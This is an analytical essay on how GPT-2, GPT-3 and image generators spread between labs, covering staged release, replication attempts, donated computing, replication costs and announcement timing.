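Grover was a model built to write fake news. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues began work on it in April and published in late May. In their tests, people found its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team also trained detectors to recognise machine-written articles, and argued that the best detector was the same kind of model as the generator.

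Zellers's team first asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2. According to Zellers, OpenAI offered them a demonstration version of one of the middle-sized models, without the weights or control over how it chose its words. The team decided they could not do their research that way and built their own model. Zellers thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers could not prepare defences against something they could not study.

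Zellers's team nevertheless kept its largest model off the internet at first. It sent the weights to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers looked up their names on Google. By September the team saw little harm in publishing the weights, since other large models were already available.

OpenAI did give some outsiders access to GPT-2. Its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), named four partner institutions, which studied disinformation, extremism, bias and the detection of machine-written text. The legal agreements took extensive negotiation. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access to such models. A board might have treated the Grover team more generously and given it one less reason to build a rival model.

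### Leahy's copy and the argument that stopped it

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had no research project that needed the model. He told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He considered himself a hacker, and the secrecy attracted him. He said OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth" and "it was much cooler to do something scary". He suspected that this mystique would put off established researchers.

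Bostrom had warned of an attention hazard, in which trying to suppress information draws attention to it, as happened with *Spycatcher*. Leahy said that the withholding of GPT-2 had this effect on him. He said his other main reason for copying the model was that Google was lending him the computers for free.

He estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him "basically 80% of what you need". It defined the model's structure, but he had to write the parts that read the data and ran the training. He had never used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, or Google's specialised chips. The work took him about 200 hours during a university vacation, and he valued the computing at around $43,000. He thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done it if they had access to the machines.

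Leahy's copy turned out to be much weaker than he had believed. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important training settings. OpenAI had withheld its data and training code, which did make the model harder to copy. This seems to have protected it only briefly, though, since Zellers guessed that Leahy would have got far better results with another month and more money.

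Leahy also emailed OpenAI when he made his announcement, and by the next day he was on a video call with its policy head Jack Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark explained the misuse risk in more detail than OpenAI had in public, with examples such as Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing.

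A researcher at MIRI, which Leahy admired, then changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. He said that releasing this model would probably do little harm, but that it mattered how labs would behave when they had built something truly dangerous and needed time to make it safe. If other researchers mock or undercut any lab that waits, he argued, labs will learn to rush. He saw the withholding of GPT-2 as an early attempt to establish a habit of waiting, which Leahy would be helping to defeat.

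Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm, and he kept the model to himself. The argument that persuaded him was about a race between labs, a reason OpenAI had not given in its announcement. It applied even to a model as weak as his, which could hardly have helped a propagandist, because publishing it would still have shown that a lab's request for time could be ignored.

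### Two public copies

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, put a full-sized copy online on 22 August. Like the Grover team, they had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not obtained access. They also wanted a public version that researchers could compare later models with. On standard tests their copy generally scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest, which OpenAI had released two days earlier.

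They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice but received no answer, and they did not contact OpenAI's policy team before publishing. A prompt call like Clark's to Leahy might not have stopped them, because they had set out to show that withholding the model was futile.

Estimates of the cost of copying GPT-2 vary widely. Gokaslan and Cohen used computing worth about $500,000, but that covered ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train one for under $10,000. Shevlane puts the cost at $25,000 to $50,000, while Salesforce researchers estimated $250,000 for the original. Even the highest figure was small for a technology company, and many university departments could afford the lower ones.

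Salesforce released CTRL in September. Its users could specify a style, such as that of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories, whereas critics had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. The company's researchers argued that publication would help others build defences, and that scientists could not be expected to restrain themselves. They consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, who supplied a list of questions but made no recommendation. Salesforce kept its answers confidential. Shevlane considers the exercise more theatrical than substantive, though it suggests that by then a company felt it had to justify releasing a model.

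Each release also made later ones easier to defend. Zellers's team cited other public models when it released the largest Grover, and Cameron acknowledged that the spread of similar models contributed to OpenAI's decision in November. The staged release lasted nearly nine months, but a model of roughly GPT-2's quality was publicly available after about six.

### Free computing from Google

Grover, Leahy's model, the Brown copy and CTRL all ran on Google's cloud computers. Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's graphics processors. Developers have to adapt a large model's training code to the type of chip they use, so anyone who later builds on that code will find it easiest to use the same chips. Google therefore stood to gain customers if researchers published GPT-2-like models that ran on TPUs.

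Leahy had basically given up after finding that the chips Google lent him had too little memory. When Google's research-cloud team wrote to ask for feedback, he mentioned what he was trying to build, and the team offered him a far more powerful cluster. Gokaslan and Cohen got computing power through someone at their university who knew the team's head. According to Gokaslan, Google was happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly, because it did not want headlines about handing out "dangerous compute".

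Gokaslan called GPT-2 "really good marketing" for TPUs, because for a time training such a model on NVIDIA's chips took much more programming. NVIDIA then published its Megatron code, which splits the training of a very large model across many graphics processors. Developers of later language models adopted the code, but NVIDIA withheld the Megatron model itself. A company that sells chips profits when others train models, so it has a strong reason to publish training code and much less reason to give away a trained model.

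For hardware suppliers, OpenAI's demonstration was evidence of demand. Both companies could make a race between labs cheaper to enter, whether or not they wanted one. Leahy would have needed $43,000 without Google's help, and by his own account he had already stopped.

### Companies that waited

Several companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its employees told Shevlane that releasing one sooner would have been unfair because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 also waited, although it thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion weights and did not publish it.

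In early 2020 Google and Microsoft each announced language models larger than GPT-2 and withheld the weights. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to concern about the risks of generated text, and NVIDIA's to fear of bad publicity. He had helped design the policy, so he had an interest in believing it worked. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold large models. Still, AI21 and Hugging Face said publicly that they were following OpenAI's lead, which is better evidence of its influence than the timing alone.

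Shevlane explains the difference between companies and universities by their power to prevent a release. A company can review papers before publication and forbid its employees to release a model, while a university has little power to stop a student. OpenAI's norm therefore held best among the organisations with the most computing power. It did not restrain small groups, which had less to lose and which Google was equipping for free.

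### The charge of publicity

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. They claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to get attention. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl pointed out that withholding a good model both inflated its importance and prevented anyone from checking it.

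Some facts supported the critics. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, and some of them tried the model before other researchers could. It was also moving away from its original non-profit structure and raising capital. Shevlane adds that a lab can hardly warn about a new danger without seeming to claim credit for a breakthrough, because the warning and the claim both depend on the work being new.

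Others defended the decision at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, while people relied heavily on social media for the truth.

Solaiman and colleagues describe what OpenAI did with the time it gained, though the main text of their report does not directly answer the accusation. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output. Its partners at Cornell University found that readers judged hand-picked fake articles from the two largest models about as credible as real ones from the *New York Times*. OpenAI also monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no significant attempts at it. It could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, who would not plan it in public.

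OpenAI could have got headlines from the samples alone, so this work suggests it wanted more than publicity. Yet the same report supports part of the criticism. Its contributors believed that media attention after the launch had led people to discuss misusing GPT-2, and noted that such talk had declined by mid-May. The attention probably did no great harm, since these people showed little technical understanding, but OpenAI's announcement had exposed them to the idea.

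OpenAI's second aim, changing the profession's habits, required both publicity and caution, which the critics treated as alternatives. Withholding a model in secret could not have changed those habits. Google and Microsoft withheld weights in 2020 with much less fuss, but their quiet decisions set little example for others. The attention may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests, though labs' letters and testimony are better evidence of that motive than this episode is.

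### How far to trust the interviews

Shevlane's interviews indicate that OpenAI did not persuade Leahy that GPT-2 was dangerous. The sequence of events could suggest otherwise, because Leahy announced a release, spoke to OpenAI and then cancelled it. The MIRI researcher, whom Shevlane also interviewed, supported Leahy's account and recalled making the argument he described. Interviews are particularly useful when an action is public but several different reasons could explain it.

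Leahy's and Cameron's accounts are less reliable on how much each reason mattered. Leahy mentioned both OpenAI's secrecy and Google's free computers, and he cannot know whether he would have tried with only one of them. Cameron described OpenAI's motives after the controversy, when a long-term plan to change norms would have sounded better than a misjudged fear of fake news. But OpenAI's Charter, written the year before, refers to future safety concerns, so he probably did not invent the plan afterwards.

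Shevlane's sample of 37 people is also skewed. Most of the researchers he emailed did not reply, and he suspected that those who did were unusually interested in risk or publication. He could not interview the teams behind the quiet decisions at Google, Microsoft and Facebook. His account of why Google supplied the computing comes mainly from Gokaslan, who received some of it. Leahy's alternative theory was that someone on Google's team found the whole thing funny and wanted to see what would happen.

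## Case studies of the language models that followed GPT-3

Other developers matched GPT-2 in about six months but took nearly two years to copy GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020 and offered only through its API. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of reports that Ben Cottier completed for the research group Rethink Priorities in December 2022, traces how such models spread from one developer to others during that time. It also ranks publicity against the other factors that helped rivals catch up.

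### Nine models and a database

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted roughly 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He wrote nine case studies, including one of GPT-3. *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* defines a GPT-3-like model as a densely activated network that predicts text, trained with at least 10²³ FLOP of compute and enough data to approximately follow the known scaling laws. In a densely activated network, every weight takes part in every prediction. Scaling laws are formulas for how a model's errors shrink as it gets more weights, text and compute. OpenAI researchers had published some in January 2020.

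GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and a model could qualify with a third of that. Developers can also waste compute, and Cottier concedes that the threshold is a flawed guide to ability. Two of his nine cases fall below it, but he found them interesting for other reasons. In a wider search up to September 2022, he counted 13 qualifying models, including GPT-3.

Cottier put the details in a public database, which he warns is incomplete and does not necessarily use the most reliable sources. Many of his figures are estimates, given with ranges that he thinks are 90 per cent likely to contain the true value. Some of these ranges span a factor of ten.

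The case studies could cover only models that somebody had announced. As with the copies of AlphaGo, labs that gave up left no public record, so the case studies can show the feasibility effect but cannot measure the discouragement effect.

### Who followed, and when

The table gives Cottier's estimates of when developers finished training the main models that followed GPT-3, and his judgement of how each compares with it. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights.

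| Training finished | Announced | Model and main developers | Weights | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About October 2020 | 2021 | PanGu-α (Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and others, China) | 207bn | Worse |
| December 2020 | December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280bn | Better |
| By May 2021 | May 2021 | HyperCLOVA (Naver, South Korea) | 204bn | Perhaps as good |
| About June 2021 | August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21, Israel) | 178bn | Similar |
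| About July 2021 | 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | 530bn | Better |
| About July 2021 | October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 (Inspur, China) | 245bn | Probably as good |
| About September 2021 | December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu, China) | 260bn | Probably as good |
| About November 2021 | April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 540bn | Better |
| January 2022 | February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20bn | Worse |
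| January 2022 | May 2022 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 175bn | Similar, later revised to worse |
| July 2022 | July 2022 | BLOOM (BigScience, an open collaboration) | 176bn | Similar, later revised to worse |

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, so it had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It did not announce Gopher for another year. Anyone going by announcements would have concluded that Naver caught up first, after 12 months, and that DeepMind took more than 18. The time between a demonstration and a rival's announcement can therefore greatly overstate how long the rival took to catch up.

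This also weakens Cottier's inference that the developers who followed GPT-3 probably began their projects after it appeared. He bases the inference on the fact that nobody announced a similar model for a year after GPT-3, although a year is more than enough time to build one. Meta's OPT project took 78 days from start to trained model. But DeepMind had a finished, unannounced model for half of that year, and others may have had unfinished ones.

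The number of weights is a poor measure of how close a follower came to GPT-3. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, which lists many of the same followers, cautions that the larger ones are not necessarily better. A rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175bn × 300bn, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. PanGu-α had more weights but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, so it used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixth as much. Cottier suspects that its developers ran out of time or money, or hit a technical fault they could not fix. For HyperCLOVA the rule gives nearly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, but one database lists less than a tenth of that, and Cottier was only 50 per cent confident that the model equalled GPT-3.

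Cottier originally counted Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, as the first explicit attempt to copy GPT-3 that succeeded. His definition of success required a developer to train the same design from scratch and come within 2 per cent of the original's scores. OPT barely met it, averaging about 2 per cent lower on 14 tests. Readers then told him that people who had used both models found OPT much worse. In January 2023 he added a note accepting that OPT and BLOOM were very likely significantly weaker than GPT-3 overall, and said he would probably no longer call OPT a successful replication. On that stricter view, nobody is known to have faithfully copied GPT-3 before ChatGPT came out.

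### What a copy cost

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12m ($5m–33m) | $1.7m ($1.5m–2.3m) |
| All computing, including trial runs | $49m ($15m–130m) | $6m ($4m–10m) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The totals in the second row depend on Cottier's guess that a project's total computing cost is two to five times that of its final training run. He checked this guess with one expert.

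OPT was cheaper to train than GPT-3 mainly because of better hardware. Meta used NVIDIA's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient for training as the V100 chips OpenAI had used, at a similar rental price. Any developer who waited two years would have got that saving, even without OpenAI's disclosures.

Cottier also modelled how far skill can replace money. His formula amounts to

total cost = K × D × P / U.

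At 2022 prices, the computing for GPT-3's final training run would have cost about $0.8m on rented A100 chips running at their theoretical maximum speed. The total computing cost of copying the model also depends on the share of that speed the team achieves, the fraction of the list price it pays, and how much computing it uses in all compared with the final run. A leading lab that owns its computers might achieve 50% of the maximum speed, pay 30% of the list price and use twice as much computing as the final run, for a total of about $1m. A small team that rents chips for a year and makes more mistakes might achieve 30% of the maximum speed, pay 63% of the list price and use five times as much computing as the final run, for a total of about $8.6m. Allowing for error, Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven labs could have copied GPT-3 on $2m. With $10m, four people who between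 them had two years' full-time experience of models with over a billion weights could have done it.

In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, which it had used to train its Chinchilla model. The laws implied that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Cottier used them to calculate that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should predict text as well as GPT-3. Training it would take 6 × 15bn × 1.17tn, or about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

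### Obstacles for the smaller groups

Cottier ranks access to computing as the biggest obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, and expertise as the second. In his model of an average project, computing costs 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times. He puts the cost of assembling GPT-3's raw training text at $660,000, a small sum by comparison. He was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a company with more than $10m that did machine-learning research, sometimes in partnership with universities or states.

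The scarce expertise was mostly in engineering. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so engineers must split the work across hundreds and keep them all in use. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, told Cottier that this gave companies an advantage over universities. A researcher at an AI safety lab told him that training such models takes less creativity than most people believe, but requires a team that can understand what goes wrong. Almost no team of fewer than ten people succeeded.

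EleutherAI originally set out to reproduce GPT-3. One of its founders was Connor Leahy, who had chosen not to release his copy of GPT-2 in 2019. The group first used free computing from Google, but it wasn't enough, and CoreWeave, a young cloud company, then let the group use NVIDIA chips for free. Leahy told Shevlane that in return EleutherAI tested the hardware and helped CoreWeave work out what customers training such models would need. The group got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. Sid Black, who did most of the work on that model, thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the skill to reproduce GPT-3 and lacked only chips. Cottier thought this was probably too optimistic, because the team never had to deal with the problems of training a full-sized model.

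These cases are evidence for two of the three accelerants Cottier lists: donated computing and open tools. French state agencies gave BLOOM computing worth more than $3m. OPT, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used NVIDIA's Megatron code, which Black found frustrating to extend but "really fast". Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner. He expects leading labs such as Google and DeepMind to gain less from code released a year or more after a model, because they have their own.

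### Whether DeepMind and Google lacked conviction

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the engineers and the data. Cottier argues that before GPT-3 they had not realized how useful models like it would be or how predictable the benefits of scale were. If he is right, they resembled the doubtful lab in the entry example.

His best evidence comes from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and became the last-named author of the Gopher paper. Irving told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The Gopher paper calls the model "inspired by OpenAI's pioneering work on GPT-3".

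Irving's account suggests that GPT-3 had a smaller effect on DeepMind than the word "insight" implies. Some people at DeepMind were convinced of the value of scale months before the GPT-3 paper, and GPT-3 seems to have helped the organisation commit more resources to work already under way. Some of the earlier conviction may have come through hiring, since Irving had just left OpenAI, the lab that believed most strongly in scale. He and his colleagues wanted large models for alignment research, so safety research contributed to building a more powerful system, which is close to what MIRI had feared.

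Irving did not specify what he meant by "GPT-3". He could have meant the paper, the publicity after it, or things that people at DeepMind had heard before publication. Cottier could not separate these possibilities.

Google's case is more doubtful. Google finished PaLM about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, although Turc said that labs like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI did. She did not know whether it would have been a priority. Cottier infers that Google was relatively uninterested in scaling language models.

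But his definition covers only dense models, and Google was also scaling up sparse ones, which use only some of their weights at a time. In 2020 its researchers published GShard, a method for training giant sparse models, and in January 2021 they published Switch Transformer, a similar design for models with a trillion weights. Google evidently believed in building larger models, but it may have doubted that dense models like GPT-3 were the best way to do it. If so, GPT-3 changed Google's choice of design more than its willingness to spend.

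Turc also said that GPT-3 had not surprised researchers at the cutting edge and was only "impressive from an engineering point of view". Cottier's anonymous researcher at a safety lab, however, recalled that other groups were training larger models every few months but that it was not clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient. Both accounts could be right if researchers had expected GPT-3's results but their managers had not. OpenAI's scaling laws had been public since January 2020 and had set off no visible rush by May, which fits the idea that more people are persuaded by a working model than by a formula. However, four months is a short time for a large company to change its plans.

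### Attention came from users

OpenAI tried to avoid hype in the GPT-3 paper, and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. The wider public took little notice at first. Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1 to 2 per cent of their eventual peak from 28 May to 11 July 2020, then jumped to 36 per cent and peaked in the week of 19 July.

Users of the API caused the surge by posting their experiments on Twitter. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. Their frequency rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The tweets with the most likes and retweets showed the model writing working software, which was far easier to appreciate than the results in the paper. Outsiders therefore produced GPT-3's most effective demonstration, which OpenAI made possible by giving them access.

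The dates of the followers' projects are too vague to show whether developers were responding to the GPT-3 paper or to the publicity six weeks later. A rival that committed money in June was responding to the paper or to private knowledge, whereas one that did so in August could have been responding to the paper or the publicity. DeepMind began Gopher's main training run in November 2020. Naver said it had introduced supercomputers that October, about three months after the surge in publicity. Buying a supercomputer usually takes months, so Naver may well have decided before July, but its announcement does not confirm this.

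The surge also varied by country. As a share of all Google searches, interest was highest in China, followed by South Korea at about a third of China's level. The United States ranked seventeenth. This seems to fit the burst of Korean and Chinese models in 2021. However, China blocks Google, so the few people who search with it there are probably more technical than the average user.

### How well the ranking holds up

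Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important accelerating factor, ahead of donated computing and open tools, but his evidence for publicity's effect is much weaker than his evidence for the other two. He can name the groups that received free computing and the models that used Megatron's code. For publicity, he relies mainly on the search figures, the gap between GPT-3 and earlier trends in compute, and remarks from a few researchers. He writes that he is "very uncertain" whether hype strongly influenced any particular leading lab. His guess that GPT-3 saved DeepMind and Google some months rests on much the same evidence.

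Part of the difficulty is that he defines hype as both the attention a result gets and the belief that it is worth copying or pursuing. A DeepMind manager who read the GPT-3 paper in May, ignored Twitter and approved a larger budget would count as influenced by hype. This definition covers almost everything a rival could learn from GPT-3 except the technical details. The case studies give reasonable support to the claim that GPT-3's results hastened other labs' work, but much less to the claim that the excitement of July 2020 did.

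The ranking also combines two groups of developers with different needs. EleutherAI had set out to copy GPT-3 from the start, so donated computing mattered most to it. Google already had the chips but needed a reason to use them on this kind of model. Separate rankings would put donated computing first for small groups and the GPT-3 result first for the leading labs.

### Power and closed access as motives

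The followers' stated aims suggest that some were reacting to what GPT-3 could do and others to OpenAI's refusal to share it. *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, another part of Cottier's series, makes a similar distinction, arguing that the lack of access to GPT-3's weights created enough demand for several groups to spend millions of dollars on open alternatives, while companies' most obvious incentive was to build products on their own models.

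**BLOOM** is the clearest reaction to closed access. BigScience, which the company Hugging Face started with French state support, said in its announcement that only a few industrial labs could fully use large language models and that it was releasing BLOOM "to change this status quo". Meta gave a similar reason for releasing OPT, writing that restricted access had "limited researchers' ability to study how and why these large language models work". It let approved researchers download the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could qualify.

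**Jurassic-1**, a model slightly larger than GPT-3, was a rival product from AI21, which had followed OpenAI's lead in 2019. AI21 had raised a reported $34.5m in total and spent a few million dollars on the model. It said it wanted to speed up AI development and make the technology more widely available, and it let anyone try the model for free. But it kept the weights private and charged for heavier use, much as OpenAI did. Commercial interest explains most of these choices, though perhaps not all of the free access.

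**HyperCLOVA** had a national purpose as well. Naver presented it as Korea's first "super-scale AI" and promised to lead an era of "AI for all". The technical paper's title shows GPT-3's influence by describing the models as "Korean Generative Pretrained Transformers", using the full form of GPT. Naver was reacting to GPT-3's power, but it also had a market that OpenAI had barely served.

Several interests motivated the development of **PanGu-α**. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 mainly on English text, and Last Week in AI points out that even an earlier Chinese model with only 2.6 billion weights suited users in China better than GPT-3 did. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which helped build PanGu-α, has government backing. The team trained the model with MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning software, so the project also advertised Huawei's tools.

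The sizes of these models are further evidence of GPT-3's influence. Before GPT-3, the largest language model was Microsoft's, with 17 billion weights. The models from AI21, Naver, Huawei's group, Inspur and Baidu had between 178 and 260 billion, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Companies working independently are unlikely to have chosen such similar sizes. However, Cottier was looking for models of roughly this scale, which exaggerates the pattern, and Google trained a smaller one, with 137 billion.

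The two motives affected the race between developers differently. Developers who reacted to GPT-3's power mostly tried to surpass it or adapt it to another language, and all nine GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT were of this kind. Those who reacted to closed access tried to reproduce GPT-3, and their models came out after DeepMind and Google had surpassed it. The open models let far more people study and use such systems, but Cottier doubts that they helped the leaders much. If OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights in 2020, Meta and BigScience would have had little reason to build their models, but DeepMind would probably still have trained Gopher.

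## The order and spacing of image-generator announcements, 2021–2022

Developers took many months to announce models comparable to GPT-3, but announcements of image generators came much closer together. Google published its Imagen paper 47 days after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, and announced a video generator six days after Meta announced one. These short gaps mainly suggest that several teams were already working on the same problem, rather than reacting to each other, since no company can build such a system in six days. The groups that set out to copy DALL·E after OpenAI declined to release it took six months or more.

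### Thirteen announcements in 21 months

OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), a blog post, showed pictures that a network with 12 billion weights had made from captions. A separate network compresses each picture into 1,024 tokens, and DALL·E predicts these tokens one after another from the caption, much as a language model predicts text. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s newest AI models draw and recognize objects more efficiently* (2021) reported that OpenAI announced DALL·E at the same time as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. For each caption in the post, DALL·E made 512 pictures and OpenAI kept the 32 that CLIP scored highest. OpenAI says it selected nothing by hand except the thumbnails and a few stand-alone pictures.

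| Date | System and developer | What the developer showed | What the developer released | Relation to DALL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2021 | DALL·E and CLIP (OpenAI) | Pictures from captions; scores for how well the two match | DALL·E samples; smaller CLIP models | |
| May 2021 | CogView (Tsinghua University, Alibaba and BAAI, China) | Pictures from Chinese captions | Code, weights and demo | Benchmark |
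| July 2021 | DALL·E mini (Boris Dayma and others) | A much smaller copy of DALL·E | Code, weights and demo | Stated model |
| 20 August 2021 | LAION-400M (LAION, a volunteer group) | 413 million pairs of images and captions | Captions and links to the images | Stated spur, with CLIP |
| November 2021 | ruDALL-E (Sber, Russia) | Pictures from Russian captions | Code and weights | Stated model |
| December 2021 | GLIDE (OpenAI) | More realistic pictures | Paper and a smaller model | Benchmark |
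| 6 April 2022 | DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | Sharper pictures, and edits to existing ones | Paper; access for invited users | Predecessor and benchmark |
| 23 May 2022 | Imagen (Google) | More realistic pictures than DALL·E 2's | Paper and test captions | Benchmark |
| June 2022 | Parti (Google) | Pictures from long, detailed captions | Paper | Benchmark |
| July 2022 | Midjourney, open beta | A picture service for the public | Hosted access | No paper |
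| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI and partners) | Pictures from captions on a home computer | Code and weights | Separate line of research |
| 29 September 2022 | Make-A-Video (Meta) | Short videos from captions | Paper and samples | Compared with earlier video systems |
| 5 October 2022 | Imagen Video (Google) | Five-second videos from captions | Paper and samples | Extension of Imagen |

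During this period, the field moved from predicting picture tokens to diffusion, in which a network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the caption. DALL·E, CogView, DALL·E mini, ruDALL-E and Parti all predict picture tokens, while GLIDE, DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion use diffusion. The groups copying DALL·E in 2021 were therefore reproducing a design that OpenAI would soon abandon.

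Image quality improved quickly. A common test measures how far the statistics of a model's pictures differ from those of real photographs, and lower scores are better. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Imagen, reports scores of 17.9 for DALL·E, 12.2 for GLIDE, 10.4 for DALL·E 2 and 7.3 for Imagen.

### Gap and build time

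Dates alone can sometimes rule out a showcase as the cause of a later project:

latest possible start = date of the later announcement − shortest possible build time.

If the latest date the second team could have started work is before the showcase, the showcase could have affected only when the team announced its system and how it presented the results.

Applying this to DALL·E 2 and Imagen requires an estimate of how quickly Google could have built Imagen. If Imagen took 78 days, as Meta's OPT did, Google must have begun by 6 March 2022, a month before OpenAI announced DALL·E 2.

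It is very unlikely that Saharia and colleagues developed Imagen and wrote the paper in the 47 days between the announcements. They trained at least ten smaller models to compare ways of reading captions, redesigned the networks that enlarge the pictures, and had 275 people judge the results. The final training run alone might have fitted into that time. Imagen's main network needed 2.5 million training steps, which would have meant completing one every 1.6 seconds, and Google used 256 of its own AI chips.

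The history of the method also suggests that Google started earlier. Diffusion models match their captions much more reliably with classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans published in 2021. Both worked on Imagen. OpenAI followed Google's researchers in using this technique for DALL·E 2.

DALL·E 2 affected how Google tested Imagen. The Imagen team wrote a set of 200 difficult captions, called DrawBench, and took some of them from an online forum about DALL·E 2 and from a critical analysis of it published in April 2022, so it must have finished the set after OpenAI's announcement. Three OpenAI researchers let Google use pictures from DALL·E 2 in the comparison, a degree of cooperation that would be unexpected in a bitter race. Human judges preferred Imagen's pictures, both for realism and for how well they matched the captions, though Google ran the comparison itself.

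A paper's account of its own motives can mislead readers about whether one image generator inspired another. Saharia and colleagues call DALL·E 2 "concurrent" work, which fits the dates much better than the idea that DALL·E 2 inspired Imagen. Their introduction, read alone, suggests that it did, because they write that image generators had "captured widespread public attention", cite DALL·E 2 as an example, and say they introduce Imagen to pursue this direction further. Researchers often write the introduction last, when they know which work is attracting attention.

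The test rules out only DALL·E 2 as the reason Google started work on Imagen. GLIDE came out five months before Imagen, and the original DALL·E more than sixteen months before, so either could have prompted the project. The test also doesn't account for what researchers at OpenAI and Google had heard privately.

DALL·E 2 built on OpenAI's earlier models CLIP and GLIDE. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) describe its two stages in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. One network turns the caption into the kind of numerical summary that CLIP would make of a matching picture, and a modified GLIDE draws a picture from that summary. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls the result "a mixture of GLIDE and CLIP with a lot of engineering behind it". Ramesh and colleagues judged their pictures about as good as GLIDE's, but more varied. Some of their samples came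 from a "production version", so OpenAI was apparently already preparing a product.

Google built both Imagen and Parti, and announced Parti about a month after Imagen. The survey *RenAIssance* (2023) finds that Parti follows long captions better than Imagen does. Parti uses DALL·E's token method, so Google can hardly have made it by adapting Imagen in the month between the announcements. The company was evidently developing two competing designs at once. Parti might have looked like a hurried response to Imagen if it had come from a different company.

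### Two video generators in six days

The video generators are a clearer case because their announcements came so close together. *Make-A-Video* (2022) describes how Meta extended an image generator to video. The model learns what things look like from captioned pictures and how they move from videos without captions, so Meta did not need a large collection of captioned videos, which was hard to find.

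Imagen Video processes captions with the same kind of language model that Imagen uses, makes a rough video, and then alternates between adding detail and adding frames. *A Survey of AI Text-to-Image and AI Text-to-Video Generators* (2023) lists Imagen Video's output as 128 frames of 1280 by 768 pixels at 24 frames a second. Google could not have designed and trained this chain of networks in the six days after Meta's announcement.

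Google had published an earlier text-to-video method that year, with Ho as lead author, and *Make-A-Video* discusses it, so if either company learned from the other's published work, it was more likely Meta. Meta's announcement may have hurried Google's six days later, since that is enough time to finish a paper early, but the dates can't show whether it did.

### CogView's claim to independence

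In *CogView* (2021), Ding, Yang and colleagues write that DALL·E "independently proposed the same idea" and came out earlier. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI art, also calls the two systems concurrent. CogView has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 30 million images with Chinese captions.

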